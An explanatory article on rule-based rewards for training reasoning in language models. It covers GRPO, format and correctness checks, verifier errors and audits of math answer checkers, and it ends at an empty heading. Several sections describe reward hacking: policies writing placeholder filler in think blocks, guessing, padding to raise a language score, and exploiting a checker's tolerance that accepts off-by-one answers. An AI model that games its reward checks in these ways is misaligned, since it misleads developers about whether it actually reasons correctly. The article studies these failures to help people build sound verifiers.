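# Rule-Based Rewards for Mathematical and Logical Reasoning: Format, Correctness, Completeness and How They Fail

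## What is a rule-based reward?

A rule-based reward is a numerical score that a program with fixed rules gives to a language model's response during training. The program finds the final answer in the response and compares it with an answer key. It may also check the layout. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to make higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers use these rewards mostly for mathematics, logic and programming, where a program can check an answer.

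The main alternative to a rule-based reward is a learned reward, in which a second neural network, trained on human preferences or labels, estimates how good a response is. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) adds self-reward, where the model supplies its own training signal. The case for rules is mostly practical. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a program returns the same score every time with almost no computation, and a developer can work out in advance what behaviour the score will encourage. But rules need a task that a program can check, and a program can check only some features of a solution. Each of these features is a proxy for good reasoning, and a response can have it without being well reasoned.

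### The training loop

The *policy* is the language model being trained, and a *rollout* is one complete response it produces to a problem. The *verifier* is the program (sometimes a second model) that turns a response into a reward. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is training on a verifier's scores instead of learned human preferences.

Suppose the problem is "What is 16 divided by 64?" and the reference answer is 1/4. The policy samples four rollouts, which differ because sampling is random.

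| Rollout | Working | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Divides 64 by 16 instead | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| C | Thinks that 16 goes into 64 five times | 1/5 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Strikes out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |

The last column comes from *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same problem. The result is the rollout's *advantage*:

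A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 have a mean of 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from that mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1.

The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update, and its size sets the strength. GRPO makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts A and D more probable and those in B and C less probable. It limits how much one update can gain from changing these probabilities, and it penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so D gets full credit for striking out the sixes, a trick that gives the right answer for 16/64 but fails for nearly every other fraction.

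Because the comparison is relative, the same reward can carry different weight in different groups. If only one rollout in four succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, whether all four were right or all four were wrong. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that such groups are common even when the verifier is right, and that one variant of GRPO discards them. A bonus that every rollout in a group receives also has no effect, because it raises the mean by the same amount.

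The formula works with rewards from any source. *DeepSeekMath* took them from a learned reward model and sampled 64 rollouts per question. GRPO differs from the older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in its baseline. PPO trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

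### Format, correctness and completeness

Most rule-based rewards for reasoning combine some of three components: format, correctness and completeness. A *format reward* gives credit for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required tags, box or order. This lets the verifier find the answer and shows where the reasoning stops, which a reader may want to see. The program checks the markers and their order, but not whether the text between them is an argument.

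A *correctness reward* is given when the verifier finds the final answer equivalent to the reference answer. Developers want to reward solving the problem, but the reward usually depends only on a short string near the end of a long text. Wang, Guo and colleagues motivate *PRIME*, a benchmark of 2,530 hard college-level science and engineering problems, by noting that outcome checks reward correct answers with incorrect derivations. Rollout D is a small example of this.

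People usually argue from anecdote about how much of the reasoning a correctness reward misses. This is hard to measure in mathematics, because no program can determine for certain why a model arrived at its answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) instead uses decision tasks built from explicit, executable rules, where a program can check the stated reasons as exactly as the decision itself. A verifier given only the outcome ranked faithful explanations above unfaithful ones no better than chance, with a selection error of 0.504, because an outcome check cannot distinguish between explanations that end in the same decision. These tasks are, however, much more neatly structured than written algebra.

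*Completeness reward* is the most ambiguous of the three terms because people use "complete" in at least three senses. The problem "Find all real numbers x with x² = 9" illustrates the differences.

- The response is finished. It reaches its natural end and does not run into the length limit halfway through a calculation. A program can observe this directly, because a model emits a special end marker when it stops.
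- The answer covers everything the question asked for. "x = 3" is finished, but it gives one solution of two. A program can count the matching parts if the reference lists them.
- The argument covers every step it needs. A response may give both 3 and −3, check that each one works, and never show that there are no others. Its answer is complete and its proof is not. An answer key is no help here, because what is missing is a piece of reasoning.

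Rewarding one kind of completeness does not reliably produce the others. A model can finish its response but leave out part of the answer, or give the full answer with only part of the argument.

### Where the design came from

The term RLVR comes from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented recipe for turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. They kept the usual set-up for reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function, which gave a reward of 10 if the response was correct and 0 otherwise. They chose the value 10 from pilot experiments and did not tune it further. A response that never produced its end marker, and so was incomplete in the first sense, received a penalty of −10. They trained with PPO on 29,946 prompts, which were school word problems, competition mathematics, and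 instructions with constraints that a program can check.

Lambert and colleagues described the idea as a simpler form of earlier methods and noted that others had already used answer matching to improve performance in mathematics alone. They extended it to a range of tasks within a general training recipe. Test scores rose in all three targeted areas. Adding a learned model's scores to the verifiable reward made the results noisier and generally worse. Their paper, the first to use the name RLVR, already reported overoptimization, with average performance across all their evaluations usually falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

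*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach famous. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began as a raw base model and learned from a reward with two parts:

Reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The reward gave equal weight to answer correctness and response format. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a specified form, such as a box, so that rules could check it. The model earned the format reward by enclosing its reasoning in designated tags. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

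In the *Nature* version of their work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote that the reward signal depended only on the correctness of final predictions. Taken literally, this omits the format reward, but their point was that no rule graded the content of the reasoning. They deliberately left that content ungraded because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

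*DeepSeek-R1* also explains why no neural reward model scored the reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. It did use learned reward models for general conversation, where rules were no use, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to hacking. This is a good reason to prefer rules where they are available, but it is little evidence of how well rules resist hacking in similar training.

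### Can a policy hack an exact rule?

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, gave a reward of 1 for a matching mathematical answer and 0 for anything else. For programming problems, the reward was the share of tests that the code passed. In line with recent work, they described exact match with the ground truth as "unhackable". Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey with a similar view, based on the claim that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

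How confident an answer sounds has no effect on a string comparison. But if the rule is wrong, a program that applies it perfectly will still make two kinds of errors.

A *false negative* is a correct response that the verifier rejects. For example, if the reference is 1/2 and the policy writes 0.5, a checker that compares strings rejects the answer. A *false positive* is a wrong response that the verifier rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that, in an audit of mathematics verifiers, one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, so it would have accepted 12,346 when the reference was 12,345. Most errors by rule-based checkers of mathematical answers are false negatives.

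Either error directly affects the advantages. If rollout A had written 0.25 and the verifier had compared strings, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0, 1. The one sound solution would get an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two wrong ones. The rollout that struck out digits would get +1.73, which would push the policy towards that method.

D is a false positive if the developer wanted valid reasoning, but not if they wanted only the right number. The *proxy reward* is the reward the verifier actually gives, and the *true reward* is the one an error-free judge of the intended task would give. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that leaves the true reward unchanged or lowers it.

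Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this danger exists. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, even though the owner values the second outcome twice as much. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another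 on it while being worth less to the owner.

Leaving something out of a reward can be harmless, but it rarely is when policies can act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Language models choose their tokens at random, but the theorem does not automatically apply to them because a model is limited to the policies its weights can express.

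If a verifier accepts even one wrong answer, the proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls. For example, an earlier policy might give the right answer half the time and a wrong answer that the verifier rejects the other half. A later policy might give the right answer 40% of the time and a wrong answer that the verifier accepts the other 60%. The proxy reward then rises from 0.5 to 1, while the true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

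Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never find a harmful policy that exists. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a standard which almost every proxy fails is too restrictive, and argues for a threshold on the true reward. In the version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy but the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy did. If the model in the example had answered 30% of questions correctly before training, the later policy's 40% would not count as hacking under this definition, even though the model had scored ten points higher halfway through. The looser standard seems right for deciding whether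 training was worth doing at all, but it would not show a developer that the score had later dropped.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply Skalse and colleagues' definition to this setting, with the verifier's acceptance rate as the proxy and the rate of correct responses as the true reward. They prove that the training record alone cannot reveal accepted errors. The record holds prompts, responses, verdicts and everything computed from them, and all of it would look the same if every accepted response were correct. In the example, the developer sees a reward curve that climbs from 0.5 to 1, with no sign of the loss. The proof assumes that only the verifier provides information about which accepted responses are right. That is pessimistic for school arithmetic, where a person can read a few rollouts and see the struck-out sixes, although that person is adding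 information that the reward never contained.

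## What does a format reward check?

A format reward checks which markers a response contains, how many of each, and in what order. It does not use the reference answer, so a policy can earn the full format reward on a problem it cannot solve.

The verifier needs markers to find the final answer because a rollout on "What is 16 divided by 64?" may mention 16, 64, 4 and 1/4. If one of these numbers is boxed, the verifier compares that one with the answer key. Reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes first, because a language model produces each token from the tokens before it. DeepSeek therefore prompted its model to give the reasoning before the answer.

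### How the check works

Many format rewards use a *regular expression*, a short pattern that describes the shape of a piece of text. One example is a function in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, it returns 1.0 if a response encloses its reasoning in a pair of think tags and 0.0 otherwise. Suppose the policy writes this:

> (opening think tag) Divide the top and bottom by 16. (closing think tag) The answer is 1/4.

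This response passes. If the policy leaves out the closing tag and writes everything else the same, the response scores 0, although the working and the answer have not changed. With OPEN and CLOSE standing for the two tags, a pattern that behaves this way is

`^OPEN(?!.*OPEN)(.*?)CLOSE.*$`

The caret means the response must begin with the opening tag. The first bracket rules out another opening tag later. The second bracket matches the reasoning, and any text may follow the closing tag. `.*` matches any number of characters, including none, so the pattern also accepts an empty think block. Hugging Face's *test rewards*, a file of test cases for the function, covers that case and several others.

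| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Opening tag, reasoning, closing tag, answer | 1 |
| Opening tag, closing tag, answer, with no reasoning at all | 1 |
| Opening tag, reasoning, answer, with no closing tag | 0 |
| Reasoning and answer with no tags | 0 |
| Reasoning, closing tag, answer, with no opening tag | 0 |
| A word of text before the opening tag | 0 |
| One think block inside another | 0 |
| Two separate think blocks | 0 |

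The empty block is deliberate, since the file lists it among the valid formats with the comment "Empty reasoning". The format check in *think parser*, part of the documentation for the verifiers library, requires text after the closing tag but lists no such requirement for the space between the tags.

Some developers put the opening tag at the end of the prompt, so that the policy starts inside the think block. The response then lacks the tag, and a function like this one would give every rollout 0 unless the developer restored the tag before scoring. Equal scores have no effect under GRPO, so training would continue as if there were no format reward, and the logged format score would be zero even if the policy's layout were perfect.

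Other libraries vary the design. Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview* gives a pattern with a think block, then an answer block with nothing after it. *maxent grpo.rewards* describes a softer rule that gives partial credit for the expected tags. This can help early in training, when no rollout gets the whole layout right and an all-or-nothing rule would give them all the same score. Developers often keep the format reward small. For example, PyTorch's default for a competition mathematics dataset is 0.1 for a wrong answer in a valid answer tag, compared with 1.0 for a correct answer.

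A program can also impose a format without rewarding it. Oumi, another training library, has a function for letter-counting problems that searches for a whole number in a box and returns no answer unless it finds exactly one. It would extract a boxed 4 but not a boxed 1/4, and it would extract nothing from a response that boxed an intermediate result as well as the answer. A verifier cannot mark an answer correct without extracting it, so even a reward for correctness alone favours one layout over others.

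### Logic-RL and its list of hacks

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how a policy gets round format rules. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

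If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave. Both halves of Oliver's statement would then be false, which makes the "if and only if" true, but a knave cannot say anything true. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

A program generates the puzzles and guarantees that each has exactly one solution. The verifier only compares a list of names and roles, which avoids most of the problems that arise when a mathematical answer can be written in several equivalent ways. The system prompt specified think tags for the reasoning and answer tags for the list. The reward had two parts.

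| Component | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Correct | +1 |
| Format | Incorrect | −1 |
| Answer | Matches the solution in full | +2 |
| Answer | Readable, but does not match in full | −1.5 |
| Answer | Missing or unreadable | −2 |

The program compares the answer with the solution only if the response passes the format check. A readable wrong answer scores half a point higher than no answer, so a policy that can't solve a problem gets a higher reward by guessing.

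Xie and colleagues watched the outputs during training and revised the rules as problems appeared. They list seven behaviours they saw under the early versions. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how well a check on tags and text patterns can detect each one.

| Behaviour under the early rules | What a pattern can catch |
|---|---|
| Skipping the think block and answering directly | Missing tags, and an empty block if the rule sets a minimum length |
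| Putting the reasoning inside the answer tags | Anything there besides names and roles |
| Guessing repeatedly without proper reasoning | Several answer blocks, but not several guesses inside the think block |
| Adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer | Text outside the tags, but not nonsense inside the think block |
| Giving the correct answer in a form the program cannot extract | All of it |
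| Going back to thinking after giving an answer | All of it, from the order of the tags |
| Repeating the question, or writing "thinking process here" | Exact copies and phrases that the developer has listed |

Only some of these behaviours are reward hacking. A policy that gives the right answer in an unreadable form loses reward it deserved. A careful solver might also go back to think again after a hasty answer, and Xie and colleagues attribute this behaviour to insufficient reasoning beforehand. The clearest hack is the filler. The system prompt illustrated the layout with the placeholder "reasoning process here" between the think tags, and the policy seems to have learned that a near copy satisfied the rule.

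The revised rules required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, the conclusion to be readable and easy to extract, and the thinking to "include genuine reasoning". A program can enforce the rules about tags and extraction exactly, but Xie and colleagues' description of the reward includes no test for genuine reasoning.

### Can a pattern enforce genuine reasoning?

A format reward cannot check whether a response's reasoning supports its answer. If a response to the Zoey and Oliver puzzle passes every format rule, it will still pass when the text in its think block is replaced with sound reasoning about a different puzzle and the answer is left alone, provided the rules use the same pattern for every puzzle, as layout checks normally do. A developer could require the block to mention Zoey and Oliver, but a policy can mention them in nonsense. It can also meet a minimum length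 by padding and get around a list of banned phrases by using others. These additional rules still check only how the text looks, though they may be worth having because they stop the laziest shortcuts from being rewarded.

It is hard to tell reasoning from guessing by the surface of a response. Checking each combination of knights and knaves against the statements is a good way to solve these puzzles, but a response that lists the combinations and then picks one without checking is a guess, and it can look very similar.

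Xie and colleagues nevertheless call the final reward system "nearly unhackable". That is too strong for the format rules alone, but easier to defend for the whole system, which also scores the answer. A puzzle with seven people has 2⁷ = 128 possible answers, so a policy that writes filler and guesses will rarely earn the +2 for a correct answer, and reasoning is the most reliable way to earn it.

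The test results fit this explanation. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 0.19 to 0.89. On eight-person puzzles, which were absent from training, it rose from 0.01 to 0.67. Filler text is very unlikely to have produced these gains. The model's scores on two school mathematics competitions also rose, by 38% and 125% relative to its starting scores.

But a model can be highly accurate and still reason badly in many individual responses, and the claim about hacking rests on Xie and colleagues' own monitoring, in which they revised the rules until they stopped noticing serious problems. A stronger test would take a random sample of late rollouts and count how many think blocks support the answer that follows. The puzzles are also an unusually favourable case, because each has one short, unambiguous answer that is hard to guess. Xie and colleagues say it remains open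 whether their results carry over to large-scale mathematics or programming.

### Does training need a separate format reward?

Format rules cause problems if they are hard for the model to follow. Xie and colleagues first tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, but it kept writing blocks of Python code that broke the required layout. Removing the system prompt and penalising certain text styles did not fully solve the problem, so they chose a different model.

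In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this harm more directly by comparing a reward for correctness alone (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) with a version that gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by not putting the final answer in a box. With the penalty, the weaker Llama-3.1-8B soon produced much longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start but later lost accuracy, and its reasoning became much shorter.

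Zeng and colleagues argue that a base model, not yet trained to follow instructions, often breaks the format at first, so the penalty falls on many correct attempts. Suppose that one rollout in a group of four is right but has no box, two are wrong with a box, and one is wrong without a box. If a boxed wrong answer still earns 0, the rewards are −1, 0, 0, −1, and the advantage formula gives −1, +1, +1, −1. The update makes the only correct solution less likely and both boxed errors more likely. This explanation fits Llama well but is less convincing for Qwen, which already followed the format when training began. Zeng and colleagues do not isolate what went wrong with Qwen.

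Zeng and colleagues found that all ten base models in their study improved without the format penalty. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a set of mathematics tests rose from 10.6 to 22.0, and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 40.3 to 55.2. They recommend keeping answers checkable while giving the model as much freedom as possible in how it writes.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, also dropped the format reward and gave a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 for everything else. They started from Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. To their surprise, these models already produced well-formatted responses with high probability, and early training quickly strengthened this tendency. The prompt helped a good deal, since it described the layout, instructed the model to put its answer in answer tags and in a box, and ended with the opening think tag already in place.

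Hu and colleagues removed the format reward but still required the format. Their verifier read only the text between the answer tags, so a correct answer elsewhere scored 0. In the group of four above, every rollout would score 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the problem. Unlike a penalty, though, this would not push the policy towards boxed wrong answers. Once some rollouts are both correct and well formatted, the correctness reward reinforces the format along with the solution.

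They also report that, in their preliminary experiments, complicated reward functions could leave room for hacking, and they conclude that a minimal design "leaves no room" for it. The warning is sensible, but the conclusion goes too far, because a model can still exploit a verifier that accepts wrong answers, even if the reward function is simple.

A format reward also has little effect when the model has already learned the format. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained models to judge which of two responses is better, with a reward of 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Adding a format reward made no significant difference to performance. They explain that their models had already learned to format responses properly from worked examples written by stronger models. This result is expected, because a bonus that every rollout receives cancels out in the advantage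 formula. The cancellation does not depend on the task, so it also applies to solving mathematics problems.

The best recent evidence that format rules can matter comes from a comparison of rules for how a response ends. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model with a reward of 1 point for format plus 1 for correctness. They compared two format rules on a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model. The loose rule required a think block and allowed anything after it, much like the TRL pattern. The strict rule required a think block, then an answer block, then the model's end marker.

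Under the loose rule, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. When Tang and colleagues read the responses, they found endless garbled text after the answer. The strict rule stopped this, and they used it throughout the main training.

They describe the garbled text as the model exploiting the loose format. Since the reward did not rise, it may be more accurate to say that the reward did not discourage such text. Their training method at that stage summed the updates over all the tokens in a response without dividing by its length. They say this encourages longer responses, and under the loose rule the extra text could be anything. Their experiment compares two format rules and has no run without a format rule, so it does not contradict Hu and colleagues. It suggests that a developer who uses a format reward should specify where the response ends as well as how it begins.

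The case for making answers extractable is much stronger than the case for rewarding layout separately. A clear prompt and a capable starting model often make the separate reward unnecessary, and a harsh format penalty can seriously harm a weak model. Xie and colleagues leave open whether a model with no required format for its reasoning might do better.

### Rewarding the language of the reasoning

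The tags do not determine what language the reasoning is in. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, which made it hard to read. For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a *language-consistency reward*:

language reward = number of words in the target language / total number of words

The program calculates the proportion of words in the reasoning that are in the problem's language, so 180 English words out of 200 would earn 0.9 on an English problem. The developers added this score directly to the rest of the reward. Like a format reward, it depends only on the surface of the text. But because it is a proportion, it can still differ between rollouts after the model has learned to use the tags.

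*DeepSeek-R1* tests its language consistency reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, performance was comparable on the mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on the coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding performance because people prefer reasoning they can read.

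Xie and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that language mixing harms reasoning and recommended a penalty for it. Their model often used Chinese words in its reasoning although all its training puzzles were in English, and responses that contained certain foreign words generally earned lower answer scores. However, a hard puzzle could cause both the mixing and the wrong answer. DeepSeek's comparison is better evidence because DeepSeek changed the reward itself. Suppressing the mixing did not improve accuracy in that comparison.

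The trade-off is sharper when the model reasons less well in the target language. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a small model, M-Thinker-1.5B, to reason in the language of the question. Without the language-consistency reward, accuracy went up, but the model answered every question in English.

Policies can hack this kind of reward too. M-Thinker's version used an off-the-shelf language detector to pass or fail the whole response. A second reward came from a stronger model, which rated how well the reasoning matched reasoning in another language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that M-Thinker trained this way often produced poor reasoning in the target language, with many Chinese and English words mixed in. The policy probably kept the English and Chinese patterns that earned the second reward and inserted just enough of the target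 language to pass the detector.

DeepSeek's proportion of target-language words is harder to raise with a few well-placed words, because every foreign word lowers it, but padding would still raise it. A response with 80 target-language words out of 100 scores 0.8, and adding 100 words of filler in the target language would raise the score to 0.9 without changing the reasoning.

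## How does a program judge an answer correct?

A program judges an answer by finding it in the response and testing whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. Testing equivalence is the hard part because a correct answer can be written in many ways. A person marking "What is 16 divided by 64?" would accept 1/4, 0.25, 25% and "x = 1/4", but a program accepts only the forms its rules cover.

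### From response to verdict

Most checkers for mathematics take some or all of these steps, in roughly this order.

| Step | What the program does | How a correct answer can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Finds the final answer in the response | The policy writes "So it's 1/4" and the program looks only for a box |
| Normalise | Removes differences in spelling, such as spaces and dollar signs | The policy writes "1/4." and the program keeps the full stop |
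| Compare as numbers | Converts both answers to decimals and tests whether they are close | The policy writes 0.25 and the program cannot convert the reference, 1/4, to a decimal |
| Compare as expressions | Turns both answers into algebra and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero | The policy writes "x = 1/4" and the program compares an equation with a number |
| Stop | Gives up after an error or a time limit | The policy writes an equal but very complicated expression |

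The program usually runs the comparisons in sequence and accepts the answer as soon as one succeeds. An answer of 0.25 can therefore fail the string comparison but pass the numeric one. Extraction failures are harder to recover from, because they leave the later steps with nothing to compare. Since a wrong answer also needs to pass only one comparison, each one added to accept more correct answers may also accept some wrong ones.

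The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, shows how much extraction can matter. It measured accuracy with this kind of program and required models to end with a set sentence that began "Final answer is". According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the old checker extracted nothing from a response that ended "So it's 1/9" or one that put the number 5 in a box. Hugging Face replaced it with Math-Verify, an open library for comparing mathematical answers, and rescored all 3,751 submitted models on 1,324 difficult problems. The average model's score rose by 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because those models usually box their answers. Math-Verify also improved the steps after extraction, so extraction does not explain the whole gain, but Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift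 scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

A developer can make extraction looser, for example by taking the last number in the response. This finds the answer in "So it's 5", but it also extracts 64 from "The answer is 1/4, which I checked by multiplying by 64". A loose search may also pick up a number from an abandoned attempt in the policy's reasoning. To prevent this, one of the reward functions in Hugging Face's TRL library deletes the reasoning before searching for an answer. If the reference is 1/3 and the policy boxes 1/3 inside its reasoning but never states a final answer, the response scores 0.

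How much normalisation a checker needs depends on how the answers can be written. XTuner, another training library, checks school word problems by testing whether the extracted answer exactly equals the reference, which works well if every answer is a whole number written in the usual way. Algebra needs more rules. In LaTeX, the notation that most mathematics data sets use, `\frac{1}{2}` and `\dfrac{1}{2}` are the same fraction printed at different sizes, but a string comparison treats them as different unless a rule converts one to the other. Too much normalisation can make a checker accept wrong answers. For example, a checker that strips units would accept 5 metres when the reference is 5 centimetres.

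Comparing answers as expressions can fail because the program misreads one of them first. The leaderboard's old checker turned the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 into the number 0. If it did the same to the reference, any other equation ending in "= 0" could pass. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar fault in the Qwen2.5 models' checker, which lost the exponent when it read a². They compared five checkers before training their own models and ruled this one out.

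They also dropped Prime Verifier, the checker from Cui and colleagues, because it occasionally stalled. A stalled comparison can hold up a whole training step, so developers usually set a time limit and have to decide what reward to give when the program reaches it. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment*, part of a training library, the score after an error or a timeout is 0.0, so a correct answer that the program could not process gets the same score as a wrong one.

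### An audit of four checkers

Hugging Face earlier estimated that about 94% of its own reference answers pass a standard checker, and attributed the failures to LaTeX parsing. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) investigates which forms of answer cause such failures.

Xin tests answer checkers by altering reference answers in ways whose effect on correctness is known in advance, so no one has to judge the altered answers. Some changes, such as adding a full stop or replacing 1/3 with 12/36, cannot change an answer's meaning, so a checker that rejects the result has produced a false negative. Adding 1 to a number always makes it wrong, so a checker that accepts the result has produced a false positive. Xin applied 43 such transformations to 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

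Two of the checkers were Math-Verify with different settings, one looking for answers in LaTeX and the other only for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third was a string normaliser derived from the code for *DeepSeekMath*. The fourth was a cascade that compares answers as strings, then as numbers, then as expressions.

| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Rewrites that received a verdict | Accepted, out of those with a verdict |
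|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100.0% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100.0% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100.0% | 53.8% |

The two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites, so reporting only that a model's answers were "checked with Math-Verify" leaves out important information. Xin recommends that papers state the checker, its version and its settings.

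The audit leaves out forms that a checker is not documented to handle, so the four acceptance rates do not come from quite identical inputs, although Xin describes them that way. The string normaliser, for instance, is not marked down for rejecting every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. This is fair when looking for bugs but less useful for choosing a checker, because a policy that writes 12/36 loses its reward whether or not the documentation covered unreduced fractions. With the excluded forms put back, Xin's figures imply that the string normaliser accepts about 87% of all 31,266 correct rewrites and the plain-expression setting about 42%. This slightly widens the range and removes the string normaliser's lead over the cascade.

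The last two columns of the table separate rejections from failures to return any verdict. The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite. It failed only through errors in reading the answer, which occurred for every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. Xin argues that an audit should report errors separately, since a checker that crashes on every input would otherwise get credit for accepting no wrong answers. The distinction also helps a developer find the fault. But it makes no difference to the policy if the training code gives 0 for an error, as NVIDIA's does. The cascade and the string normaliser would then give almost the same rewards for these rewrites, even though the cascade fails by crashing and the normaliser fails by rejecting correct answers.

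Xin found that both settings of Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop or a line break followed. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's failures. Xin concludes that the main problem is careless string handling, which is much easier to fix than trouble parsing difficult mathematics.

The practical advice is good, but the 93.0% depends heavily on the mix of rewrites in the audit. About half of them, 15,704 out of 31,266, changed only whitespace or punctuation, and the LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of those. It also rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but there were only 634 of them, so they added far fewer rejections to the total. Sets are rare in Xin's real data too, which is a reason to care more about punctuation, but a policy that boxes its answer will normally put the full stop outside the box, where it does no harm. Xin acknowledges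 that the different rewrites are not equally common in real responses.

### Why 10,001 can pass for 10,000

The cascade's one systematic false positive comes from its numerical test. Some tolerance is necessary, because a policy may write 0.333333 for 1/3, and the old leaderboard checker rejected exactly that. The cascade uses a *relative tolerance* of 0.0001, which means that it accepts an answer a for a reference b if

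|a − b| ≤ 0.0001 × |b|

An answer that is off by one passes if 1 ≤ 0.0001 × |b|, where b is the reference answer, so it passes whenever |b| is at least 10,000. The program therefore rejects 9,999 when the reference is 9,998 but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. The allowance grows with the reference, and at one million the program accepts any answer within 100.

Xin's data match this exactly. Among the off-by-one answers that received a verdict, the cascade rejected all 1,081 with references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with references of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers. The cascade's overall false-positive rate of 16.0% doesn't show that its errors depend on the size of the reference. This matters because a policy could earn full reward every time on counting problems with large answers while regularly miscounting by one.

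A tighter tolerance means an off-by-one answer passes only when the reference is larger, but it also rejects correct answers that have been rounded. The evaluator in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* has a default relative tolerance of 0.000000001, so an off-by-one answer could pass only if the reference were at least a billion. But 0.333333 differs from 1/3 by one part in a million, and a numerical test that strict would reject it. Since no single tolerance suits both counts and rounded decimals, a better rule would probably be to require exact equality when the reference is a whole number and allow a tolerance only when it is not.

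### How often do checkers reject correct responses?

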